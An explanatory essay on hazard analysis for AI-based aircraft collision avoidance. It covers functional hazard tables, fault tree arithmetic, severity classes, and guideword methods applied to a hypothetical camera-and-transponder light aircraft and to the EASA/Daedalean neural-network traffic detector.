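# Functional hazard analysis and fault tree analysis for AI-enabled collision avoidance

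## Collision avoidance and the hazard analysis methods applied to it

A collision avoidance system detects nearby traffic, estimates whether a collision is about to happen, and warns the crew or steers the vehicle clear. Before such a system enters service, engineers have to work out how it could cause an accident or fail to prevent one. Two standard methods for this are functional hazard assessment and fault tree analysis. A functional hazard assessment is a table of the ways each function can fail, with the effects and severity of each failure. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks one unwanted event into its causes so that engineers can calculate how likely the event is.

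Engineers developed functional hazard analysis and fault tree analysis around parts that wear out and software that programmers write to a specification. A trained neural network does not wear out, and no programmer wrote its behavior line by line, but it makes countable mistakes. Engineers disagree about how to represent such a component in a hazard analysis.

### From sensor to maneuver

Collision avoidance is the last of several layers that keep aircraft apart. Airspace design separates some traffic in advance (eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes, westbound aircraft at even ones), and air traffic controllers separate aircraft further during the flight. The onboard system matters mostly in the final minute before an impending collision. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) put the current rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision in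 650 million flight hours. For general aviation in the United States, which is mostly small private aircraft, they give a rate of about one in 4 million, roughly 160 times higher. They list the lack of collision avoidance equipment in small cockpits among the reasons.

An encounter occurs when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close enough to need avoiding. During an encounter, a collision avoidance system repeats six functions in order: sense, detect, track, judge the threat, choose an advisory, and act. One example is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which US rules require on large turbine-powered aircraft. TCAS interrogates the intruder's transponder by radio, receives its identity and altitude, and calculates its range from the delay of the reply. Software combines successive replies into a track, an estimate of the intruder's position and motion, and then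 extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to the closest point and the predicted miss distance both fall below set thresholds, TCAS issues a traffic alert or, when the threat is greater, a resolution advisory, which gives the pilot a vertical maneuver to fly. To choose the maneuver, TCAS first compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond, and keeps the direction that leaves more vertical distance. It then selects the gentlest maneuver in that direction that still gives the required separation.

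ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, selects advisories using a table of numbers instead of rules. For each combination of relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the table lists the expected total penalty for every available advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest value. A computer calculated these values by working backwards from the moment of collision, using a probability model of how intruders move and how quickly pilots respond. The calculation used a large penalty for colliding and small penalties for alerting or for reversing an earlier advisory.

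Machine learning is used at two points in this chain: detection and the choice of advisory. Gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder, in which case a camera can detect them but a radio cannot. Finding objects in camera images is hard to program by classical means (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*), so developers train a network on labeled images. For the choice of advisory, researchers have trained networks to replace the large ACAS X table. In both cases, the analysis treats the trained model, its hardware, and its pre- and post-processing as one part of the system, called the learned component.

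To measure how well a whole system performs, engineers simulate large numbers of encounters and count near mid-air collisions. A near mid-air collision is an event in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The definition lets a simulation treat aircraft as points, and Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one such event in ten is an actual collision. The usual summary figure is the risk ratio:

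risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

Earlier modeling estimated that TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of roughly 0.125) when one of the two aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 (a risk ratio of roughly 0.016) when both carry it and both crews comply.

So a fully working TCAS on one aircraft leaves about an eighth of the risk. Some of that risk does not come from failures. Katz and colleagues show that a simplified version of the ACAS X logic has a region where a collision is imminent and the best action is to issue no advisory, because it is too late for a climb or a descent to prevent it. An analyst who looks only for failed parts would miss this hazard. A limit of this kind, where a function works as designed but is inadequate for the situation, is called a functional insufficiency.

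### A light aircraft with two channels

A hypothetical light aircraft has two channels for detecting other aircraft. The camera channel is a learned component consisting of a forward-looking camera, a processor, a network trained to mark other aircraft in the image, and software that turns the marks into tracks. The transponder channel is a conventional radio receiver that computes other aircraft's positions from their transponder signals. A single alerting function warns the pilot if either channel reports an aircraft on a collision course, and the pilot carries out any avoidance maneuver.

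The aircraft and all the numbers given for it below are invented, but the design is a natural one. The camera can detect a glider that has no transponder, and the radio can detect an aircraft hidden in haze. Together they should miss very little, and the hazard analysis has to establish whether that is true.

### Listing what can go wrong

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes nonbinding advisory circulars that describe acceptable ways to comply with its rules. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), the circular for small airplanes, defines functional hazard assessment as a systematic examination of airplane and system functions to identify the failure conditions that a malfunction or a failure to function could cause. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft with a harmful effect, caused by one or more failures. The method originated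 in aircraft certification, and its standard form comes from ARP4761, a recommended practice that the engineering society SAE first issued in 1996.

In practice, a group of experts fills in a table. For each function, they write down how it could fail, the phases of flight in which the failure matters, and its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and then assign a severity. Because the table covers functions rather than equipment, they can start before the design is fixed. For the invented aircraft, one function is "warn the pilot of conflicting traffic". If that function stops and a light comes on to show it, the pilot goes back to looking out of the window, as pilots without the equipment do all the time. If no light comes on, the pilot may be relying on a warning that will never come, so the experts would grade this failure condition as more severe, even though the same equipment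 has failed in the same way.

Functional hazard assessment is the first step of a longer process described in two SAE documents. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, and ARP4761A covers the safety assessment that runs alongside it. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues describe the order of work in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*. Engineers assess hazards for the whole aircraft, then for each system. At both levels, they follow this with a preliminary safety assessment, which turns the hazards into requirements on the parts before the parts are built. Once the parts exist, a final system safety assessment, which includes fault trees and a search for common causes, must show that the finished design meets those requirements. When the FAA published its current rule in the Federal Register (2024), it gave the purpose of this process as identifying the risks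 in the design of aircraft systems and showing that the systems meet their safety requirements.

The table at the start supplies the safety requirements, the top events of the later fault trees, and the severities that decide how much checking each function gets. Mbaye and colleagues warn that a poor assessment leads to the wrong requirements, and a team can then test and verify the system rigorously against those requirements and still have an unsafe aircraft.

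Guideword analysis is another way to build the list. British chemical engineers at ICI developed it in the 1960s as the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, and it has long been used in the oil, gas and nuclear industries. The team takes each flow in the system and applies a fixed set of words to it: "no", "more", "less", "late", "other than". For example, the transponder channel sends the range to an intruder to the alerting function. "No" gives a missing range. "More" gives a range that is too large, so the warning comes too late. "Late" gives a range that was right two seconds ago, and "other than" gives the range of a different aircraft. The words are crude, but they make the team consider deviations that would not have come up in a free discussion. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) applied the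 method to the control of a dam's spillway gate and identified 18 deviations across only five control parameters.

### Severity, safety objectives and development assurance levels

FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the severity classes for large airplanes. The safety objective for each class is the highest acceptable probability of a failure condition in that class.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed frequency in words | Average probability per flight hour |
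|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too burdened to be reliable, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
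| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. By Katz and colleagues' count, the world's jet transports fly about 75 million hours a year, so an event with a rate of one per billion flight hours would occur about once in 13 years across all types combined.

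The FAA first assigned numbers to these words in 1982, when aircraft were quickly gaining safety-critical systems and the agency wanted to keep that growth from raising the accident rate. It has never accepted meeting the numbers as sufficient on its own. In its 2024 circular, the FAA calls a design that meets them "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is calculated to be. The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent of each other.

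Severity also determines the development assurance level, which newcomers often confuse with the safety objective. The level runs from E, for functions whose failure has no safety effect, to A, for those whose failure could be catastrophic, with some allowance for protection elsewhere in the architecture. It governs how thoroughly developers must review requirements, test, and document their work. Software developed to level A has been through the most demanding process, but that process does not measure its failure rate, so it does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

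Safety requirements are less strict for small airplanes. The 2011 circular divides them into four certification classes and accepts more frequent catastrophic conditions in the other three classes than in commuter airplanes, because a single strict standard would have made terrain warnings and modern displays too expensive for the lightest aircraft. The FAA cites a study of its Alaska demonstration program that found a significant safety benefit and fewer accidents with the four classes. The argument seems sound as far as it goes, since a warning device that fails more often than an airliner's can still save lives in a cockpit that would otherwise have none. It also applies to the invented aircraft, given how often small aircraft collide, but it assumes that pilots will keep looking outside as much once they have the device.

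### Fault trees and their arithmetic

A fault tree estimates the rate of an event too rare to measure directly, such as one that should happen once in a billion hours, by combining measurements of how often parts like receivers and power supplies fail. H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. One drawback, as Delseny and colleagues observe, is that the result depends partly on the analyst's assumptions about how failures spread through the system.

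The unwanted event, called the top event, goes at the head of the diagram. Below it the engineers write its immediate causes, then the causes of those, and join them with gates. Under an AND gate all the inputs must occur for the output to occur. Under an OR gate any one is enough. The branches end in basic events, which are causes that the engineers do not break down further and to which they may assign a probability. For two events A and B:

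AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), if A and B are independent

OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which is roughly P(A) + P(B) if both are rare

Events A and B are independent if A occurring does not change the probability of B. If they are not independent, the probability of the AND gate's output is P(A) × P(B given A), where P(B given A) can be as high as 1.

Suppose that the invented aircraft meets intruders that carry working transponders. Its camera channel misses 1 conflicting aircraft in 100, and its transponder channel misses 1 in 1,000. The alerting function warns the pilot if either channel finds the intruder, so both must miss for the warning to fail, and that is an AND gate. If the misses are independent, the probability that both channels miss is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Two mediocre channels have produced a rather good pair, and all of the improvement comes from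 the multiplication. (With a glider that has no transponder there is nothing to multiply, and the figure goes back to 1 in 100.)

The alerting function can also fail. If it does so in 1 encounter in a million, adding this event under an OR gate with the double miss raises the probability of no warning to 0.00001 + 0.000001, or 1.1 in 100,000. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. This tree has two: "camera misses and transponder channel misses", and "alerting function fails". Engineers look at the cut sets before the total because a cut set with one member is a single failure. If the top event were catastrophic, the alerting function would violate the FAA's rule however rarely it failed.

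These probabilities are per encounter, but the safety objectives are per flight hour, so converting between them requires knowing how often conflicts arise. If the aircraft meets one conflicting intruder in 1,000 flight hours, an unwarned conflict occurs at a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. Under the large-airplane table, that rate meets the objective for a hazardous condition but is about ten times too high for a catastrophic one. The result therefore depends partly on the airspace and would change if the owner moved the aircraft to a busier airfield.

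Adding a second channel reduces misses but increases false alarms. Either channel can raise a false alarm on its own, so the fault tree combines them with an OR gate and their rates add. Katz and colleagues consider unnecessary alerts harmful because they tire pilots and reduce trust.

### Random failures, systematic failures and software

The 1 in 1,000 figure for the transponder channel could have come from ordinary reliability work. A random failure occurs at an unpredictable time, through wear or chance, and engineers describe it by a rate. If a part fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Suppose the radio receiver fails once in 50,000 hours on average, without any warning, and a mechanic checks it every 100 hours. The FAA calls such an undetected failure latent. The receiver has a 1 in 500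 chance of failing in any one interval, and when it fails, it stays dead for half the interval on average. It is therefore dead for about 1 hour in 1,000, and an intruder that arrives at a random moment has that chance of going unnoticed. A warning light that came on as soon as the receiver failed would lower this probability more than a much better receiver would.

A systematic failure, by contrast, happens every time the same triggering conditions occur, because of an error in design, specification or training. Hand-written software fails only in this way. If a program mishandles a climb through 10,000 feet, every copy will mishandle every such climb from the day of delivery, and use will not make the error worse. Manufacturers can look up failure rates for resistors and connectors in reliability handbooks, but no such handbook exists for programming errors, and a team that knew enough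 about an error to give it a rate would fix it instead.

Aviation practice therefore puts hardware failure rates into the fault tree and addresses software errors through rigorous development. Engineers may include a software error in the tree to see which cut sets contain it, but they do not assign it a number. The FAA's definitions support this division, because errors in requirements, design or implementation may cause failures but do not count as failures themselves. According to the FAA, exhaustive testing can find the errors in a simple system, but for a complex one it may be impossible, because not all the system's states can be determined, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Developers use development assurance instead, with more of it where a malfunction would do more harm.

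The FAA also considers it currently unfeasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews or mechanics. The analysis may assume that a pilot will take the required action if they can recognize the warning and the action does not overload them. The simulations behind ACAS X instead model the pilot's response time as a probability distribution. The two approaches are used to answer different questions, so a fault tree for the alerting function and a risk ratio for the whole system can both be correct while giving very different impressions of how safe the aircraft is.

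The camera channel's 1 in 100 might come from a test in which the network missed 100 of 10,000 intruders; it does not come from a handbook. A network with fixed weights will usually repeat its mistake if it receives exactly the same image again, and by that standard its misses are systematic, like those of any other software. But no two flights deliver the same images, so the pilot cannot predict the misses and they look random. Delseny and colleagues, who came mostly from the French aerospace, rail and car industries, argued that learned components suffer from both kinds of error, while a standard such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles considers only systematic errors in software. They concluded that current software standards do not apply to learned software and that industry needs new ones. One can accept their description without accepting that conclusion, but the multiplication above still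 needs justification, because it treated a count of misses on test images and a wear-out rate as the same sort of quantity.

### What the methods take for granted

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended", so someone must have stated what the part is intended to do. This is easy for the receiver, which should decode valid transponder signals above a certain strength, but surprisingly hard for the camera channel. A complete statement would have to specify the distance at which the network must mark an aircraft, how much of the aircraft a cloud may cover, and whether it must also mark balloons and large kites. If the statement has gaps, two competent engineers can disagree about whether a missed object was a failure.

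The methods also assume that a system consists of separable parts, each of which works or fails on its own and affects the others only through the connections in the diagram. Some accidents do not fit this assumption. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the crew of one followed an instruction from air traffic control that conflicted with the advisory from TCAS. Katz and colleagues attribute part of the problem to TCAS logic that performs poorly when behavior departs from its assumptions. A fault tree for the TCAS equipment would have shown no failed component that explained the collision.

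Rates also have to be stable. The formula works for the receiver because its failure rate stays much the same from month to month. A camera's miss rate varies with haze, low sun and the background behind the intruder, so 1 in 100 is an average over the conditions the testers happened to fly in. Delseny and colleagues add that, as far as they know, classical safety assessment does not quantify the uncertainty in its results. Engineers compensate by choosing pessimistic figures, restricting the claim to foreseeable conditions, running several kinds of analysis on the same system and revising their work after accidents. These practices are sensible, but they work best when there is a long service record to draw on.

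The analysis of the invented aircraft relied most on the assumption of independence, which is fragile even in systems with no learned component. In the dam study, Frempong-Kore and colleagues supplemented the guideword analysis with a bow-tie, a diagram of the barriers before and after one unwanted event. Conventional guideword analysis treats deviations as accidents with separate causes, and a conventional bow-tie treats barriers as failing independently. Neither assumption held once the analysts allowed for a cyberattack. Barriers that had looked independent shared network equipment that one intruder could take over, and an attacker could cause several deviations together that the safeguards would not detect.

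Finally, the list of events has to be complete or nearly so. A cause missing from the tree adds nothing to the total, so omissions always make the computed risk too low. Mbaye and colleagues find that ARP4761A prescribes the columns of the hazard table and gives examples, but offers very little guidance on how to identify the functions. They also find that the functions listed often vary with the expert who does the analysis.

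## Listing the hazards of a learned traffic detector

In the first half of the method, engineers list the ways a traffic detector could endanger an aircraft and grade each one by its consequences. This requires no probabilities, so they can do it without deciding whether a neural network has a failure rate, even if they disagree about the later steps. They begin with a table of failure conditions for the alerting function, then examine in more detail the data that passes between the camera, the network, the tracking software and the alerting logic.

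### A hazard table for the light aircraft

The table below lists five ways the light aircraft's traffic warning can go wrong, with two grades for each. The first grade is for the aircraft described so far, which has a pilot. The second is for a version with no pilot, in which a flight computer steers away from traffic and has no other means of avoiding a collision.

| Failure condition | Effect with a pilot | Severity with a pilot | Severity as the only means of avoidance | What the severity depends on |
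|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert lost, crew told | Pilot goes back to searching by eye | Minor | Minor with no intruder near, hazardous with one | Whether anyone or anything else can take over the search |
| Alert lost, nobody told | Pilot may wait for a warning that never comes | Major, or hazardous with an intruder on a collision course | Hazardous, or catastrophic with an intruder | How much the pilot still looks outside |
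| False alert | Pilot searches for an aircraft that is not there, or turns away from it | Minor in cruise, major near the ground | Major in cruise, catastrophic near the ground | Height, other traffic, and how often it happens |
| Late alert | Pilot has too little time to find the intruder and turn | Hazardous | Catastrophic | Closing speed and the time a maneuver takes |
| Alert pointing the wrong way | Pilot searches the wrong part of the sky, or turns toward the intruder | Hazardous | Catastrophic | Whether the pilot sights the intruder before turning |

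The grades with a pilot stop at hazardous because the pilot may still see the intruder in time, even though a collision would be just as deadly. Each grade depends on what the pilot is assumed to do, so removing the pilot raises it. On the FAA's scale for large airplanes, each step up in severity lowers the acceptable probability by a factor of 100. The same camera and network can therefore be reliable enough to assist a pilot but fail a hundred times too often to replace one.

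How late an alert can safely come depends on how fast the aircraft are closing. Two light aircraft flying head-on, each at 120 knots, close at about 123 meters per second. Suppose the network first detects the intruder at 2 kilometers, 16.2 seconds before collision, and the pilot needs 12 seconds to find it, decide and turn. The tracking software receives one image per second and reports an aircraft only after three detections in a row. If the network detects the intruder every time, the alert comes with 14.2 seconds left. If it misses the third image, the count starts again and the alert comes with 11.2 seconds left. One miss in six images has then made the alert 0.8 seconds too late, although no part of the system has broken.

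### The assessment by EASA and Daedalean

Between July 2020 and May 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software, studied a real system of this kind. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and gives its functional hazard assessment.

A camera on the nose of the aircraft takes 12-megapixel images. Conventional software masks out any part of the aircraft, normalizes the colors and cuts each image into 512-by-512-pixel tiles. The network draws a box around each airborne object in a tile and assigns it a category, such as fixed-wing, rotorcraft or drone, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A tracker then links the boxes from successive images. It treats a new detection as tentative until later ones confirm it, extrapolates the track when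 the network misses the object in an image, and deletes tracks that no longer match any detection. For each confirmed track, the system gives the position, size and time to collision, with their uncertainties. The developers kept machine learning out of the tracker to make the safety analysis easier.

Cima and colleagues assess the system both as an advisory traffic display for a pilot and as an input to a fully autonomous flight control system. They list 17 failure conditions, and the table below sets the comparable ones side by side.

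| Failure condition | Pilot advisory | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Function lost, loss indicated, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Function lost, loss indicated, threat present | Minor (no separate row) | Hazardous |
| Function lost, loss not indicated, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Function lost, loss not indicated, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output, error detected | Minor | Hazardous |
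| Wrong output, error not detected, no threat | Major | Catastrophic (no separate row) |
| Wrong output, error not detected, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The other five conditions apply only to the pilot's version. The system should suppress its output below 300 feet above the ground. If it doesn't, traffic on the ground can set off alerts during takeoff or landing, and the assessment grades this failure as major. Missing or incorrect traffic data on the cockpit display is also major. A lost or misleading video picture of the intruder is minor, because the picture is only an aid.

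None of the 11 advisory conditions is catastrophic, but two of the six autonomous ones are. The first is an unannounced loss with a threat present, for which the assessment assumes no help from air traffic control or other avoidance equipment. The second is an undetected wrong output. The assessment gives the example of a flight computer that pitches the aircraft down close to the ground to avoid traffic that it has wrongly located or that does not exist.

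The advisory grades assume that crews stay as alert to traffic once they have the device. Evidence for that assumption was outside the project's scope. Some of the autonomous grades are also hard to reconcile. An indicated loss with no threat is graded minor because the host aircraft will take appropriate action, yet a detected error is graded hazardous because a single intruder could then cause a catastrophe. The host aircraft receives a warning in both cases, so one would expect similar grades.

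Separating the rows by whether a threat is present affects the safety requirements. For example, an unannounced loss on the light aircraft without a pilot might last about an hour. The loss alone is hazardous, so the large-airplane objectives allow it at a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. If an intruder arrives during that hour, the condition is catastrophic, so the loss rate multiplied by the chance of an intruder must stay below 10⁻⁹. With one conflicting intruder per 1,000 flight hours, the catastrophic row would permit a loss rate of 10⁻⁶, so the hazardous row sets the stricter limit. The catastrophic row becomes stricter if intruders come more often than once in 100 hours.

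This reasoning works for a radio receiver, which can fail for an hour with no aircraft nearby, but not for a network that overlooks one aircraft. A network can miss an aircraft only when one is present, so the pilot has no period without traffic in which to notice the failure. The status light also stays green because the camera, processor and program are all running. An ordinary network miss on a collision course therefore belongs in the row for an unannounced loss with a threat present, which is hazardous for a pilot's aid and catastrophic for an autonomous aircraft.

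The assessment has no separate rows for late or intermittent alerts. They would presumably count as wrong output and receive the same grades, but engineers would fix them differently, so the light aircraft's table lists late alerts separately. No row mentions the last of the system's five listed functions, predicting collisions and responding to alerts. The public version also omits the fault trees and assurance levels because they are confidential.

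### Five guidewords for the data flows

A hazard table can contain the entry "alert late" without explaining how an alert comes to be late. Engineers look for the explanation in the flows of data between components. Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), a version of guideword analysis from the 1990s, does this for computer systems using only five words. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, give the original definitions, in which a "service" is any delivery of data from one component to another:

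- Omission: the service never arrives.
- Commission: a service arrives when nothing required it.
- Early: the service arrives before the intended time, measured against a deadline or against other events.
- Late: the service arrives after the intended time, measured in the same way.
- Value: the service arrives with the wrong data.

For each deviation, the design team lists its possible causes, its effects, and any design features that would detect it or protect against it. If the deviation is plausible and harmful and the existing protection is inadequate, the team recommends a change. Stefanakos and colleagues applied SHARD and a second method to a robot that holds patients in position during a breast X-ray. Many of the hazards they found involved no broken component and came from bad timing, premature actions or misunderstandings of the robot's state.

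Here are the five words applied to the camera channel of the light aircraft.

| Guideword | Camera to network | Network to tracker | Tracker to alerting logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | An image never arrives | An aircraft in the image gets no box | Detections arrive but never become a confirmed track |
| Commission | A reflection in the windshield appears in the image | A cloud, bird or dead insect gets a box | A track appears for something that is not an aircraft |
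| Early | A new image arrives before the network has finished the last one | A speck gets a box before it is large enough to identify | The tracker confirms a track on too few detections |
| Late | The image shows where the intruder was a second ago | The first box appears only when the intruder is close | The confirmed track leaves too little time to act |
| Value | Low sun washes out part of the image | The box has the wrong size, place, category or confidence | The track has the wrong range, direction or speed |

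The missed aircraft and the phantom aircraft fit easily under omission and commission. A wrong range takes more tracing, because a single camera does not measure range directly. Suppose the software infers it from apparent size:

range ≈ assumed wingspan / angular width in the image

A wrong value in the category can cause a late alert two flows later. For example, if the network labels a light aircraft with a 10-meter wingspan as an airliner with a 30-meter wingspan, the computed range is three times too large. Alerting logic that warns at 2 kilometers will then not warn until the intruder is 667 meters away, 5.4 seconds before the collision.

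Finding this chain suggests a change to the design. The logic could use the time to collision instead of the range:

time to collision ≈ angular width / rate at which the angular width grows

The wingspan cancels out of this formula, so a wrong category does not affect the estimate, but the formula depends on small differences between images. At 2 kilometers, a box 20 pixels wide grows by little more than one pixel in a second, so an error of one pixel can make the estimate badly wrong. The team would have to apply the same five words to the new version.

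Flickering detections are harder to classify. When the network finds an aircraft, loses it and finds it again, each gap is an omission, but the harm in the earlier example was a late alert. An analyst who takes omission to mean "no detections at all" could easily miss flickering.

A confident answer outside the operational design domain falls under value, if the team remembers to treat confidence as data. To produce the confidence, a network usually computes a score for each category, including "no object", and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the scores, the confidence for category i is

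pᵢ = e^(vᵢ) / (e^(v₁) + e^(v₂) + … + e^(vₙ))

The result can be treated as a probability only if the network is calibrated, meaning that it is right in 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Cima and colleagues warn that modern networks often lack this property. The formula also makes the outputs sum to 1 for any image. Cima and colleagues' system operates only until an hour before sunset. If someone flew it at dusk, the network could report "no object" with a confidence of 0.9 for a patch of sky that contained an aircraft, and that number would not show that the image was unlike those used in training.

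### Guidewords for perception

The last two cases fit SHARD's short list somewhat awkwardly. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, argue that SHARD was made for simple data, such as single numbers, and that camera images are too rich for it. They went back to the longer list from the chemical industry and considered each word for a system that interprets camera images. They rejected "before" and "after" because they care about the content of the system's picture of the world, not the order in which objects entered it. They kept the rest and added "intermittent", for an object that the system finds, loses and finds again, or whose category keeps changing.

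Their list has ten entries: no, more, less, as well as, part of, other than, reverse, early, late and intermittent. Some of these identify cases that "value" or "omission" would obscure. "Reverse" covers an approaching aircraft that the tracker reports as flying away. "Less" covers the network drawing one box around two gliders circling in the same rising air, so that the pilot avoids one and turns toward the other.

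Most of the paper's examples are real. A system for detecting the painted center lines of taxiways also marked the joints in the concrete ("more"). A Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck ("as well as"), and another misidentified the moon as an amber traffic light. When an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, its software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact ("late"). It had reclassified her several times in the preceding seconds ("intermittent"), each time discarding the record of her movement, which was evidence that she was crossing the road.

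The Tempe case is the best argument for the extra word. The changing labels would have mattered much less if the software had kept the pedestrian's track, so a team needed to consider the label changes and the tracker's reset rule together. Molloy and McDermid similarly argue that a deviation is dangerous only in some designs and situations. The phantom truck in the clouds was probably harmless, because it would disappear as the car drove on. They therefore analyze one driving scenario at a time and look for cases where the picture of the world passed to the decision-making software differs significantly from the real one.

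Ten guidewords take longer to work through than five, and the paper acknowledges that several overlap and might eventually reduce to "false positive" and "false negative". It illustrates the guidewords but does not test whether teams that use them find more hazards. For a car with automatic emergency braking, its tables state that overstating the distance to the vehicle ahead makes the brakes come on too early, and understating it makes them come on too late. These effects look reversed, since a car that computes too large a distance will brake late. The paper's cruise control table gives the correct effect for the same deviation. As printed, the emergency braking entry lists the deviation that could cause a crash as a source of driver frustration. Guidewords help an analyst identify deviations, but the analyst still has to work out their effects correctly.

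### Guidewords for data and training

Engineers can search the design of conventional software for errors. But people determine much of a network's behavior before it exists, when they collect images, label them and choose training settings. Several researchers have therefore extended guidewords to those steps.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) divides the analysis into three levels, from top to bottom: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the model. Its example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detection network to find a dock. At the top level, the deviation "no action" on the flow of data from the camera leads to an erratic path, which a second positioning system, based on sound, would mitigate.

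At the middle level, the team applies guidewords to data collection, labeling, preprocessing, the choice of training settings, and deployment. Some existing guidewords get new meanings. For example, "less" now means too little data instead of too little liquid. The new guidewords are "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). Qi and colleagues call a problem at this level a latent hazard, because a bad label cannot hurt anyone until a system acts on its consequences.

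These words apply well to the light aircraft. "Wrong label" could mean that someone marked distant gliders as birds. "Less data" could mean that the collection has hundreds of gliders seen from the side but hardly any seen head-on, when their thin wings almost disappear. "Incapable" could mean that no labeler can identify a speck four pixels wide, so someone must decide whether to discard such images. Discarding them would remove the most distant aircraft from the training data, and the pilot most needs early warning of those.

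The analysis is less convincing at the lowest level, where the team examines each layer of a small model or each block of layers in a larger one. An entry might read "imprecise extracting" of features, with too few layers as the cause and more layers as the remedy. That is reasonable advice on building networks, but nobody specified what each layer should extract, so it is hard to say what a layer has deviated from. Qi and colleagues let the team skip this level if it has found and mitigated all the hazards at the other levels.

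Connecting the levels is also difficult. The method treats a shared guideword as a sign of a possible causal link, for example between "no action" in the system and "no localization" in the model. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing guidewords is subjective, and that matching them works only if the experts happen to use the same words. They also sketch a diagram of conditional probabilities to join the levels, but its numbers are illustrative and they leave open how to use it in practice.

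A more practical use of guidewords is to decide which data to collect. *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter et al., *Journal of System Safety*, 2023), which the US Army funded, proposes doing a hazard analysis of the data set before collecting it. The paper suggests a failure modes and effects analysis, which works upward from each possible fault to its effects. It recommends starting from CV-HAZOP, a list of 1,469 entries that computer vision experts compiled by applying guidewords to the parts of an imaging scene. Each entry names a location, a guideword, a consequence and a risk.

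The developer then checks the data set against the list. If the list contains "low sun behind the object" and the data has no such images, the developer can collect some, generate synthetic ones, or add a requirement elsewhere in the system to cover the gap. Carter and his co-authors propose that developers report any remaining gaps to the certification authority. This approach is appealing because it lets an inspector find which kinds of images are missing. However, having images that match an entry does not show that the network handles them well, and the list can only contain conditions that somebody thought of.

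### Deviation from what?

A guideword names a deviation from intent, and the intent is harder to state for the camera channel than for the receiver. Training examples give most of the intent for the network, but they do not show which of their features matter. Molloy and McDermid note that developers do not explicitly specify a learned function, and that this is a challenge for classical safety engineering.

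The usual reply is that the intent comes from the system's requirements and a description of the domain in which it must meet them. Carter and his co-authors take this view in Journal of System Safety. Because machine learning does away with low-level requirements, the detailed statements from which programmers write code, they would compensate with requirements on the data and with evidence that the data is correct, complete and representative of the operational design domain. Cima and colleagues also insist that inputs in service must match the range and mix specified in the requirements, because otherwise nobody can guarantee the network's performance on new images.

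This reply largely works for the network's outputs. Testers can establish that the network missed a glider without a rule for recognizing gliders, because a person can look at the picture or the glider can carry a position recorder during the test. Omission, commission and most wrong values therefore have a clear meaning, even though no part of the network corresponds to a line of a specification.

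Defining "late" requires a number. The published operating limits for Daedalean's system include a minimum detection distance of 10 meters, but no distance by which the system must have detected an approaching aircraft. Developers can calculate one from closing speeds and reaction times, as in the head-on example, which makes "late" as well defined for a network as it is for a radio.

Describing the domain is harder. Those operating limits consist of eight parameters, including altitude, temperature, pitch, roll and time of day, along with conditions on weather and airspace, while a single tile contains 512 × 512 × 3, or 786,432, numbers. Two flights can satisfy every limit even though aircraft are much harder to detect in one flight's images than in the other's. Cima and colleagues give the example of a black helicopter, which stands out against a bright background but is nearly invisible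 against a black one. They note that the system's requirements may not include measures such as brightness and contrast. If the requirements omit them, missing the helicopter against a dark forest could count as either a deviation or a functional insufficiency.

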